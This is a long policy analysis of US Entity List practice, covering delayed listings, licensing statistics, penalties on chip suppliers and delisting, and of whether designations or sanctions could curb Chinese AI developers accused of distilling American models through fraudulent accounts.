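The rules require only a majority vote to list a firm, but Commerce also has to publish the listing, and it can apparently wait as long as it likes. The written appeals process is little help because it is for departments that lose a vote, and those that wanted these listings had won. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about the same problem with Megaspeed, which BIS listed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," Bessent said, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Trump defended Commerce Secretary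 Howard Lutnick, saying he was just being careful not to upset China.

The administration had some reason for caution. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American defense companies, carmakers and chipmakers need, and it responded to the Affiliates Rule in 2025 with sweeping controls on their export. But that rule was a much bigger step than an ordinary round of listings. CNAS cited one estimate that the rule could have raised the number of restricted Chinese parties from about 1,300 to more than 20,000.

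Holding back the listings did not prevent retaliation either. In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its separate list of Chinese military companies, which mainly affects defense contracts and does not stop American firms from exporting to the listed companies. That list now has 188 entities, including Alibaba, Baidu and BYD (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). Beijing banned exports to ten American companies the same month, and a Chinese spokesperson gave the Pentagon's additions as the reason, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026).

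The delay is hardest to defend for the less famous companies. Every American chip supplier has heard of DeepSeek and can make its own inquiries, but it may not know that an obscure Chinese electronics trader supplies drone makers. One of Reuters' sources argued that listing such companies matters more for this reason. BIS could probably have published those names first with less diplomatic friction.

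By early December 2026, there was no public sign that BIS had listed DeepSeek or CXMT. Senator Tom Cotton was still calling for a ban on CXMT on November 12 (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies later that month, but outsiders can't tell whether any of them came from the full batch, because it is secret.

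### How often can suppliers still sell to listed firms?

BIS can soften a listing by granting licenses. Between November 9, 2020, and April 20, 2021, it approved 113 of 169 applications for sales involving Huawei, according to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. Those licenses covered more than $61 billion in goods, Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported. BIS also approved about 90 percent of applications involving the chipmaker SMIC, granting 188 licenses worth more than $41 billion.

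The approval rate depends on which applications one counts. BIS denied two of the Huawei applications and returned 48 without a decision, which it does when, for example, an applicant hasn't given enough information. The approved licenses were 67 percent of all applications received, 69 percent of those BIS approved, denied or returned, and 98 percent of those it approved or denied. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that including returned applications lowers the approval rate for China as a whole by 20 percentage points.

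None of these figures measures how easy it is to supply Huawei. Companies tend to apply for licenses they expect to get and may turn down other business without applying. A licensed sale may also never take place. BIS reviewed applications for Huawei's older network technology case by case, and many of those sales may have posed little risk.

BIS kept approving licenses after the period covered by the Huawei figures. In the first three months of 2022, it approved more than $23 billion in licenses for listed Chinese companies and denied 8 percent of applications, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman at the time, thought this was far too generous. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS has argued that applications for China are mostly for commercial items less sensitive than those it controls for the whole country.

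A listing that lets through tens of billions of dollars' worth of goods is much weaker than the phrase "presumption of denial" suggests. But licenses also give officials something they can take away without imposing a full ban, much like the money ZTE had to place in escrow. BIS revoked eight Huawei-related licenses in 2024, for instance. The threat of further revocations could encourage reform if officials told the firm what it had to do to keep the remaining licenses, but there is no public evidence that they did this with Huawei.

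A new law may at least make the record easier to follow. It requires BIS to report every year to congressional committees on license applications involving listed firms, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. Congress could already request this information, but annual reports would let it compare one year with the next.

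### What happens to suppliers that skip the license?

Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, kept selling to Huawei after BIS extended its controls in August 2020 to more foreign goods made with American technology, though its two main competitors stopped. Seagate said publicly that September that it would continue. In October 2021, Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published a report accusing it of breaking the rule. BIS fined the company $300 million in April 2023, about a year and a half after the last sale.

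BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015 because of its work on supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons research. The Chinese subsidiary of Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, kept supplying the university, which bought under the alias Central South CAD Center. Some employees concealed who the customer was, and Cadence did not report the sales voluntarily. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties.

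Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, sent ion implanters to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to SMIC in China. These machines fire charged particles into silicon to change its electrical properties. Reuters reported in 2023 that prosecutors were investigating, and in February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS $252 million.

| Supplier | Listed customer | Years of sales | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales |
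|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Huawei | 2020–2021 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence | National University of Defense Technology | 2015–2021 | About $45 million | $140 million | About 310% |
| Applied Materials | SMIC | 2021–2022 | About $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

For large sales, the law caps civil fines at twice the value of the transaction. Applied Materials paid the maximum, while Seagate paid about 14 percent of its maximum. Seagate had argued that the new rule did not cover its drives, and BIS may have accepted less to avoid a long dispute over what the rule meant. BIS also let Seagate pay in installments over five years. Cadence's total exceeds twice the value of its sales because it includes criminal penalties.

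A fine deters a supplier only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the profit from the sale. BIS estimated that Seagate's fine was more than twice its net profit on the Huawei drives. If the fine is exactly twice the profit, the sale is still profitable on average unless the supplier thinks it has at least a 50 percent chance of being caught. A fine of twice the sales value is a much stronger deterrent. A company that earns 30 on sales of 100 and risks a fine of 200 should refuse the order if it sees more than a 15 percent chance of detection. These calculations leave out legal costs, prison for individual offenders and lost trust, so the real deterrent is somewhat stronger.

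Six of the seven export enforcement actions BIS took in 2026 up to June 26 involved the Entity List, according to Koren and Spicher. Seven actions is few for a bureau that has to watch sales to thousands of listed parties. But a few large fines can frighten many compliance departments, and American suppliers already pull back from Chinese customers further than the law requires. The fines probably matter most for a company like Seagate, which had a chance to sell more because its competitors were cautious.

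### Does BIS have enough staff?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. Funded positions rose 45 percent, from 403 to 585. Much of the recent money went to enforcing controls on Russia and to a new office that protects American communications technology, so only part of the increase could help BIS watch Chinese firms. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan and instead worked out its needs one budget at a time.

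Those employees also process licenses, write rules and advise exporters. CSET quotes figures showing that BIS reviewed 39,045 export license applications in fiscal year 2022. In fiscal year 2025, one BIS office answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries, about 15 percent more than the year before, according to the agency's *FY 2025 Annual Report*. More staff would help BIS check where exported goods end up and notice when a firm like Tenco changes its name.

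But a shortage of staff can't explain why additions stopped in 2026. BIS made 523 additions in 2024, and by the time Reuters reported on the withheld batch, the committee had already approved listings that BIS hadn't published. Hiring more investigators would only add to the backlog if Commerce did not publish the approved listings.

### How do firms get off the list?

BIS made 183 additions to the Entity List in 2025 and removed at least four parties. It removed three Indian nuclear organizations in January and another party in November. It removed none in the first half of 2026. In October 2024, BIS removed Sandvine for its reforms and Hefei Bitland because it had dissolved. Removals are too rare, and the reasons often too vague, to calculate a reliable success rate for firms that reform.

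BIS typically explains little in its removal notices. In 2019, for example, it removed parties in Pakistan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates "in connection with requests for removal." It could have given that explanation both for a firm that had dropped a dangerous customer and for one it had confused with another company. BIS also doesn't say in such notices how many other firms' requests it turned down.

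Diplomacy can get a party removed from the Entity List even if it has not addressed the original complaint. BIS listed the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, in 2020 over repression in Xinjiang. It removed the institute in November 2023, when Beijing agreed to act against the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl. The deal may have benefited American public health, but neither government announced any change in the institute's work in Xinjiang.

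Sanctions have a similar history. In 2025 Trump ended the program that sanctioned Israeli settlers and others in the West Bank, which removed everyone on that list at once without requiring them to show that they had changed. The Treasury also removed 38 people and companies that the Biden administration had sanctioned over Russia, roughly the usual number for a year. These figures count removals for all sorts of reasons, so they are weak evidence of how often reform leads to removal.

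Firms have a clearer way off the Unverified List, a milder BIS list for parties whose use of American goods it has not been able to confirm. They can usually get off by letting officials check. BIS removed 27 Chinese parties in August 2023 after completing checks, a few days before the commerce secretary visited Beijing. The checks needed the Chinese government's cooperation, and the timing suggests that diplomacy helped. But each firm knew what it had to prove. Officials can confirm a machine's location in an afternoon, but they would need years to see whether a spyware company had become more careful about its customers.

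### Which lists will courts review?

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, won the best-known case against a US blacklist. In January 2021 the Pentagon named it a Communist Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award that the Chinese government had given its founder. In March Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the designation, finding that the Pentagon had probably acted unlawfully because its evidence was so weak. The Pentagon agreed to drop the designation in May. Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, won a similar court order that month.

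Companies have found it harder to challenge the Pentagon's current list, which rests on a later law with a broader definition of a military company. In 2025 another federal judge, Paul Friedman, ruled against Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, and the drone maker DJI. He rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments about DJI but found that the rest justified the listing.

An Entity List designation is harder to challenge in court than Xiaomi's was. Xiaomi sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence, but Congress exempted BIS's export control decisions from that kind of review. A listed firm can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its legal powers, but these claims are much harder to win. Changji Esquel, a cotton spinner in Xinjiang, argued that Congress had not authorized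 BIS to list companies over human rights, but a federal appeals court refused in 2022 to suspend the listing.

Blocking sanctions fall in between. Courts can review the Treasury's evidence, but they defer heavily to officials on national security. Oleg Deripaska, whose companies had negotiated their removal from the sanctions list, lost his own appeal in 2022.

Judges therefore scrutinize the Pentagon's list more closely than the Entity List, even though the Pentagon's list does less direct harm to a company's supplies. Alibaba may soon run into this difference. It promised to pursue "all legal avenues" after BIS listed its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, in November 2026, Bot Mutiny reported. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips, but it cannot bring an ordinary lawsuit over the quality of BIS's evidence. It would probably do better to make its case to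 the committee and ask for removal.

### What can a firm expect?

A company's risk of being listed depends only partly on its own conduct, and for a large Chinese company in 2026 conduct may not have been the main factor. A hypothetical chip company would lose 40 if BIS listed it and 10 if it dropped the military customer that worries officials. If the committee has an 80 percent chance of approving the listing and BIS publishes every approved listing, keeping the customer carries an expected loss of 32 (0.8 × 40), so the company should drop it. If BIS publishes only one in four approved listings, the expected loss falls to 8, and the company does better to keep the customer.

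An unpublished listing could be a useful threat if officials privately told the company how to stay off the list. A company that hasn't yet lost its suppliers has more to protect than one that has already replaced them, as Huawei did. But the reported reason for the 2026 delay was the relationship with Beijing, which neither DeepSeek nor CXMT can control. Once Reuters had named them, both also had a good reason to stockpile American parts while they still could.

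Small firms may face a different risk, because a trader that buys parts for Iran's drones or Pakistan's missiles cannot use rare earths as leverage. BIS kept adding such firms to the Entity List through most of 2025. But the pause in 2026 benefited them too, including the Chinese companies linked to the drones in Poland.

A listed firm should pay more attention to who must approve its removal than to the total number of removals. Sandvine had American owners and a base in an allied country, and officials were willing to discuss terms with it. A Chinese company with state investors probably has much worse odds, even if it makes equally costly reforms, because any one department can block its removal. It may also have to wait for a summit.

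BIS could give listed companies more reason to reform, without weakening its standards, by publishing how many removal requests it receives and refuses each year and the general reason for each removal. Even if the success rate were low, knowing it would help companies judge their chances, which they must now estimate mostly from Sandvine's experience and expensive legal advice.

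## Could a designation reshape a foreign AI developer?

Two foreign AI companies have already faced a US listing or the prospect of one. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, cut its ties to China in 2024 after a member of Congress asked the Commerce Department to consider listing it. The department added Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu has since gone public and released some of China's most capable models. In 2026 American officials accused six Chinese developers, including Zhipu, of copying American models on a large scale, and threatened to blacklist companies that did so.

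### G42 changed without being listed

G42 builds data centers, develops AI models and invests in other technology companies. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so it is at least as close to its government as most Chinese developers are to theirs. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List because of its links to Chinese companies. G42 soon said it had sold its Chinese holdings and removed Chinese equipment. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president joined its board.

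The congressional request probably sped up these changes more than it caused them, since G42's chief executive had already said in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware. But the threat was well suited to G42, which wanted to build its data centers around American chips that a listing would have kept it from buying. By complying, G42 also gained a rich partner, and its government wanted that partnership too. In return, G42 sold some shares and changed suppliers, whereas Sandvine gave up markets that supplied nearly half of its revenue so that it could buy parts again.

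The evidence that G42 really changed is weaker. The sale of its holdings was announced by G42 itself, and if another Abu Dhabi fund bought them, much the same people may still control them. The removal of equipment is easier to check, at least for a partner whose engineers can visit the data centers.

### Zhipu kept growing on the list

BIS listed Zhipu for using AI development to help modernize China's military. The company kept raising money and sold shares to the public in Hong Kong a year later. In June 2026 those shares jumped more than 30 percent after the company launched its GLM-5.2 model, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access*.

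A later Zhipu model alarmed American officials. According to a joint report in which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China examined Chinese AI, an American developer found in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards agency, NIST, called Zhipu's model the most capable at cyber tasks of any open-weight model so far. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can run it.)

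Zhipu might have moved faster if it could have bought American chips freely, so its progress doesn't prove that the listing was useless. But the listing has not visibly changed its conduct. American agencies allege that Zhipu was still extracting data from American models in mid-2026, about 18 months after BIS listed it. A company that already faces a presumption of denial has little more to lose on the Entity List if it breaks other rules, so listing a developer for one kind of conduct may do little to deter other kinds.

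Zhipu's recent trouble seems to have other causes. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. In the meantime it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models three to four times the size.

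### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without controversy. The dispute is about companies that, after another developer has barred them, use false accounts to collect its models' outputs in bulk.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. By its count, they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1 percent.

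Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account deserves some caution. But OpenAI also told Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts against its own models. In April the White House said in a memo that it had information about "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China. The State Department then reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message.

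The dispute grew after July 16, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its rivals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He also alleged that the company had bought servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which it may not legally buy, and used such chips in Thailand, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as warning that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" in cases of large-scale covert distillation.

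China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard. According to a note accompanying CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries commonly use the technique. The point about common use is fair for ordinary distillation, but it doesn't answer the allegation about false accounts.

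In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness." The government's role matters for any attempt at coercion, because a company that distills on orders, rather than on its own initiative, may not be able to stop.

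It is still unclear how much these companies depend on distillation. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, notes in *AI Distillation Attacks* that training on another model's outputs doesn't always improve a model. The delay to GLM-5.5 is some of the better evidence that distillation matters. If blocking it can hold up a flagship release, it was probably quite important to Zhipu, although the report of the delay rests on anonymous sources.

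### Did anyone get listed?

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that BIS had listed any developer for distillation. In July, an administration official said talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. In a student magazine article on November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to list the companies involved.

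Three of the six appear in listing decisions, but on other grounds. Zhipu was already on the list, DeepSeek's listing has been approved but not published, and BIS listed an Alibaba subsidiary in November 2026 over the risk of chip diversion.

A cabinet secretary threatened Chinese developers with listing in July, and three agencies accused Moonshot by name in September, but by December it had not been added to the Entity List. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot could reasonably conclude that trade talks affect its chances of being listed more than its own conduct does.

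### What would a listing cut off?

A listing would most directly affect a developer's access to chips. In January 2026 the administration began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming denial. A listing would restore the presumption of denial for the named developer. That would hurt a company that hoped to buy H200s lawfully, but it would add little to the restrictions on the GB300 chips that Moonshot allegedly used, which Chinese companies already could not lawfully buy.

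A listing covers much less of the computing power that developers rent, because a developer training its model in someone else's data center may never receive a chip. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an essay in the online law and policy journal Just Security, notes that Chinese developers have rented American computing power through intermediaries, used clusters in Southeast Asia and physically carried training data abroad. In November 2026, Commerce introduced a separate rule on remote access, which threatens Moonshot's release schedule more than the unpublished talk of a listing does.

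American customers could mostly keep using a listed developer's models, since Americans may still buy or download from a listed company. Axios overstated the legal effect when it reported that a listing would effectively cut off US access to the models without a license. However, a programmer who pastes a company's private code into Moonshot's website might be exporting software to a listed party, which would require a license. The same programmer could run Kimi on an American server without sending Moonshot anything.

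An Entity listing doesn't prohibit investment either; in SenseTime's case, a separate Treasury ban did that. Zhipu went public after a year on the Entity List, which suggests that an export restriction alone doesn't deter enough investors to matter, at least when Chinese investors are eager.

Blocking sanctions would cut off far more, as the table shows.

| What the developer relies on | Entity listing | Blocking sanctions |
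|---|---|---|
| American AI chips | License required and usually refused | American companies may not sell to it |
| Rented computing power | Mostly outside the listing itself | American providers must stop serving it |
| American customers | May still buy and download | May not pay it or sign contracts with it |
| American investors | May still buy its shares | May not buy its shares |
| American websites that host its models | May continue, with more checks | Uncertain |
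| Copies already downloaded | No effect | No practical way to recall them |

The uncertainty about hosting comes partly from an exemption for "information or informational materials" in the law behind these sanctions. A website that distributes published weights would probably argue that they qualify. Many platforms would still remove a sanctioned company's models rather than pay lawyers to determine whether the exemption applies. The later Just Security essay *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* warns that sanctions would affect hosting and licensing arrangements and raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

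Blocking sanctions may also become more powerful as Chinese developers start charging for what they used to give away. According to the House committees, some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. Sanctions would forbid American companies to sign or pay for those agreements, so Washington could threaten revenue that a developer doesn't have when its American users pay nothing.

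### Weights that are already public

No designation can take back a model whose weights are already public. The House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid about $5 billion to remove and replace. An AI model is harder to remove because a user can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The committees estimate that removing a published model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

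Attackers may already be using such models. The committees cite public reports that attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, listing DeepSeek immediately afterward would not have disabled the tool.

Other Chinese developers can also learn from published models, so capabilities that one company extracted may spread to companies that never opened a false account. The later Just Security essay cites research on this kind of spread and acknowledges that controls on individual companies can't easily reach it.

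A listing can still affect a developer's next model. Weights go out of date quickly when the leading models improve every few months, and a developer that can't get enough computing power will fall behind. The case for listing a developer of open-weight models therefore rests almost entirely on models it has not yet released. Officials are also limited in what they can ask for in return for removing a developer from the list, because it can't take back weights it has already released.

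### Three proposals

In March 2026 IAPS recommended that the End-User Review Committee consider listing companies that carry out unauthorized distillation. It also asked the government to assess sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law against foreign theft of trade secrets. The President must impose at least five of twelve penalties on anyone found to have committed or benefited from a serious theft. The law also covers those who provide significant support for a theft, so it might reach the commercial services that supply false accounts. But a court would have to accept that a model's answers, taken in bulk, amount to a trade secret, which IAPS admits would be a new interpretation.

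The first Just Security essay, published the same month, proposed three steps of increasing severity. BIS would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with an exception for talks on AI safety. If that failed, the President would create a sanctions program targeting the theft of AI capabilities, bar American cloud companies from providing these developers with computing power for training, and sanction the people and account sellers most directly involved. The last step would be full blocking sanctions on the developers.

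This is the only one of the three proposals focused on changing the developers' conduct. Each step would come with clear conditions for relief, such as verifiable commitments to end the campaigns and dismantle the networks of false accounts. Starting with milder steps also makes sense as bargaining, because a government that begins with its harshest measure has nothing worse to threaten. But the plan depends on Washington taking the first step, which it apparently had not done eight months later.

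The third proposal is a bill, H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It would give the State Department and other agencies 180 days to identify foreign companies that have carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the accounts for them. The State Department would publish the attackers' names, and the President would be allowed, but not required, to impose blocking sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As of early December, there was no public sign that the bill had become law.

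As introduced, the bill also requires the End-User Review Committee to decide on listings by majority vote within 210 days. But this requirement covers only companies that officials identify after finishing the first assessment. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, the required vote would cover only companies identified in the next 30. This may be a drafting mistake. It could also work as an amnesty, since a company named in the first assessment would have a reason to stop before the next one. The committee could still list such a company under its existing powers.

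The bill has no procedure for removing a company from these lists, and it leaves the unanimity rule for Entity List removals in place. The State Department's public list would cover attacks "in the past year" and stay online for up to five years. The text doesn't make clear whether a company that stopped would come off the list after one year or remain for all five, which is a large difference for a developer deciding whether to stop.

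### Objections from those who use the models

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it. She objects that its definition of an attack relies too heavily on companies' terms of service, which vary and often forbid harmless activity. The bill's text supports her objection, because someone who trains a model on another's outputs can commit an "attack" by breaking terms that forbid it, even without using a false account. The bill also counts any foreign person who does this as an "entity of concern," so it could cover a Canadian startup as well as a Chinese one.

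Maldonado also wants a public summary of the evidence behind each name on the list, because much of that evidence would probably come from American developers whose claims nobody had independently verified. The summary would also make the bill better at getting companies to reform, since a company can't show that it has stopped doing something if it doesn't know what it is accused of.

The loudest opposition came from American companies that build on Chinese models. In July, 179 startups wrote to the administration that cutting them off from models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence," according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI policy chief, said "the Kimi Panic needs to stop." Some critics suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic want to eliminate cheap competition before they go public.

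These startups have an obvious interest in cheap models, as Anthropic does in expensive ones. But the startups mainly objected to a ban on using Chinese models, which an entity listing would not impose. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed banning open models, calling it protectionist and ineffective, though he supported limits on chip exports and distillation (Fortune, 2026). Kratsios made much the same distinction when he defended legitimate distillation as part of open innovation, and a carefully written listing could respect it. The startups still have reason to worry, because cautious lawyers at a large company might forbid Kimi as soon as its developer appeared on any list.

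Another objection is that companies are listed for the wrong reason. Kimi K3 caused most of the alarm in Washington, yet British and American government testers found it performed significantly below other leading models at cyber tasks. The open-weight model that NIST singled out for its cyber abilities came from Zhipu, which was already listed. If the danger is what a model can do, testing the model makes more sense than punishing its developer for where it got its data. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* takes this view and suggests requiring any model, Chinese or American, to pass safety tests before companies can sell it in the United States.

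That approach would at least give a developer a clear way to stay in the market. But it would depend on American companies using only approved versions, since a test can't stop anyone from downloading the weights. In October, members of both parties proposed a more modest bill that would have NIST write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Better defenses don't require a foreign company's cooperation, and the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests they can work.

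### What could a developer do to earn release?

Whether a designation could reshape a foreign AI developer depends on why BIS listed it. For a developer listed over distillation, the obvious reform is to stop collecting outputs through false accounts and to cut off the companies that supply them. This would take some time and money but wouldn't require new owners, a new business or an exit from any market, so it would be much less demanding than Sandvine's reforms.

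It is also hard to verify from outside. American developers can watch for suspicious traffic, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. But the companies that supply false accounts quickly replace banned ones, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 at once. Even if the traffic linked to Moonshot fell to zero, that wouldn't show that Moonshot had stopped, because it might have hired a better supplier.

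An auditor with access to the developer's training data could do much better. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the training examples came from a forbidden source and that the auditor could recognize every one. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 300 would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If the auditor recognized only one in ten, the chance would fall to about 26 percent, and the auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 to get back to 95 percent, which is still feasible. Making sure the developer hands over all of its data would be harder. It would require interviews with staff and access to computer systems, both of which ZTE's compliance coordinator had.

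BIS could also ease restrictions on a developer in stages. It might approve licenses for a few thousand H200 chips, wait for a clean audit, and then approve more. A company that expected another shipment every six months would have a continuing reason to comply, and officials could delay one shipment over a small breach without reimposing a full ban. Money in escrow would serve the same purpose, as it did for ZTE.

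Military ties would be much harder to resolve. BIS listed Zhipu for helping to modernize China's armed forces, and a US official has accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services. A developer that stopped taking military contracts still couldn't prevent a military contractor from downloading its published weights. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, though these don't by themselves show that DeepSeek took part. If officials refused to delist a developer while the army was using its models, the developer could meet that condition only by keeping future models closed, and even that would take years to work. It would be fairer to judge Zhipu or DeepSeek by what it sells, customizes and supports.

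### Would Beijing allow it?

The case of Manus suggests that Beijing would resist a change of ownership. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research with little supervision. Its founders started the company in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April, the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the deal.

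Manus had moved its headquarters and found an American owner, which is much of what a Chinese developer might do to satisfy Washington. Beijing still claimed a say because the technology and the people came from China. A company like Moonshot, which is still based in China and has a much more important model, is unlikely to have more freedom to leave.

China's draft export controls would formalize some of this power. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology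 policy, reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

Under those rules, a developer could probably keep selling access to its models abroad and leave its old weights online, but it might need a license to move an unreleased model or its training methods to a new parent company in Singapore. So the controls would most hinder restructuring that gives a company new owners or managers whom Washington trusts, the kind that freed Rusal from sanctions and that officials asked about at Nexperia.

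A promise to stop distilling would be easier for Beijing to accept. China's commerce ministry denies that the distillation happened, so it would lose little if a company agreed not to do it. The ministry might welcome a quiet arrangement, since its statement on Kimi K3 called for more dialogue on AI as well as threatening to respond to sanctions. But a Chinese developer could not easily sign a public agreement like ZTE's, because anyone who helped carry it out might now be sued under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as Nexperia was.

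The new export controls could also obstruct verification. Training records show how a developer builds its models, and Beijing might treat giving them to an American auditor as an export of controlled technology. An auditor from a third country, working inside China and reporting only whether the developer had passed, would reveal less, but Beijing would still have to let that auditor in. G42 never had this problem, because its government wanted American chips and had no reason to protect the company's Chinese investments.

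## Could designations govern resellers of computing power and model access?

A Chinese AI developer that can't buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in another country. If it can't open an account with an American developer, it can buy access to that developer's models from someone who has an account. Both routes depend on a reseller. Compute resellers buy AI chips and sell the use of them, while model resellers sell access to another developer's models. Some model resellers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have contracts with the developer. Others are unauthorized and rely on accounts that the developer would close if it knew who was using them.

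In November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, a compute reseller in Singapore that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. The same month, BIS published a rule on chip rentals that applies to data centers everywhere. Unauthorized model resellers have little to lose from either measure, and governments have mostly left developers to deal with these resellers.

### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business. According to Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, it started in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is also the name of the executive known in English as Alice Huang, who became managing director that month. In November 2023, a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, acquired all of Megaspeed's shares.

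TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed used Nvidia chips to build data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 and called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that money would buy about 115,000 chips.

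Alibaba seems to have been an important customer. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

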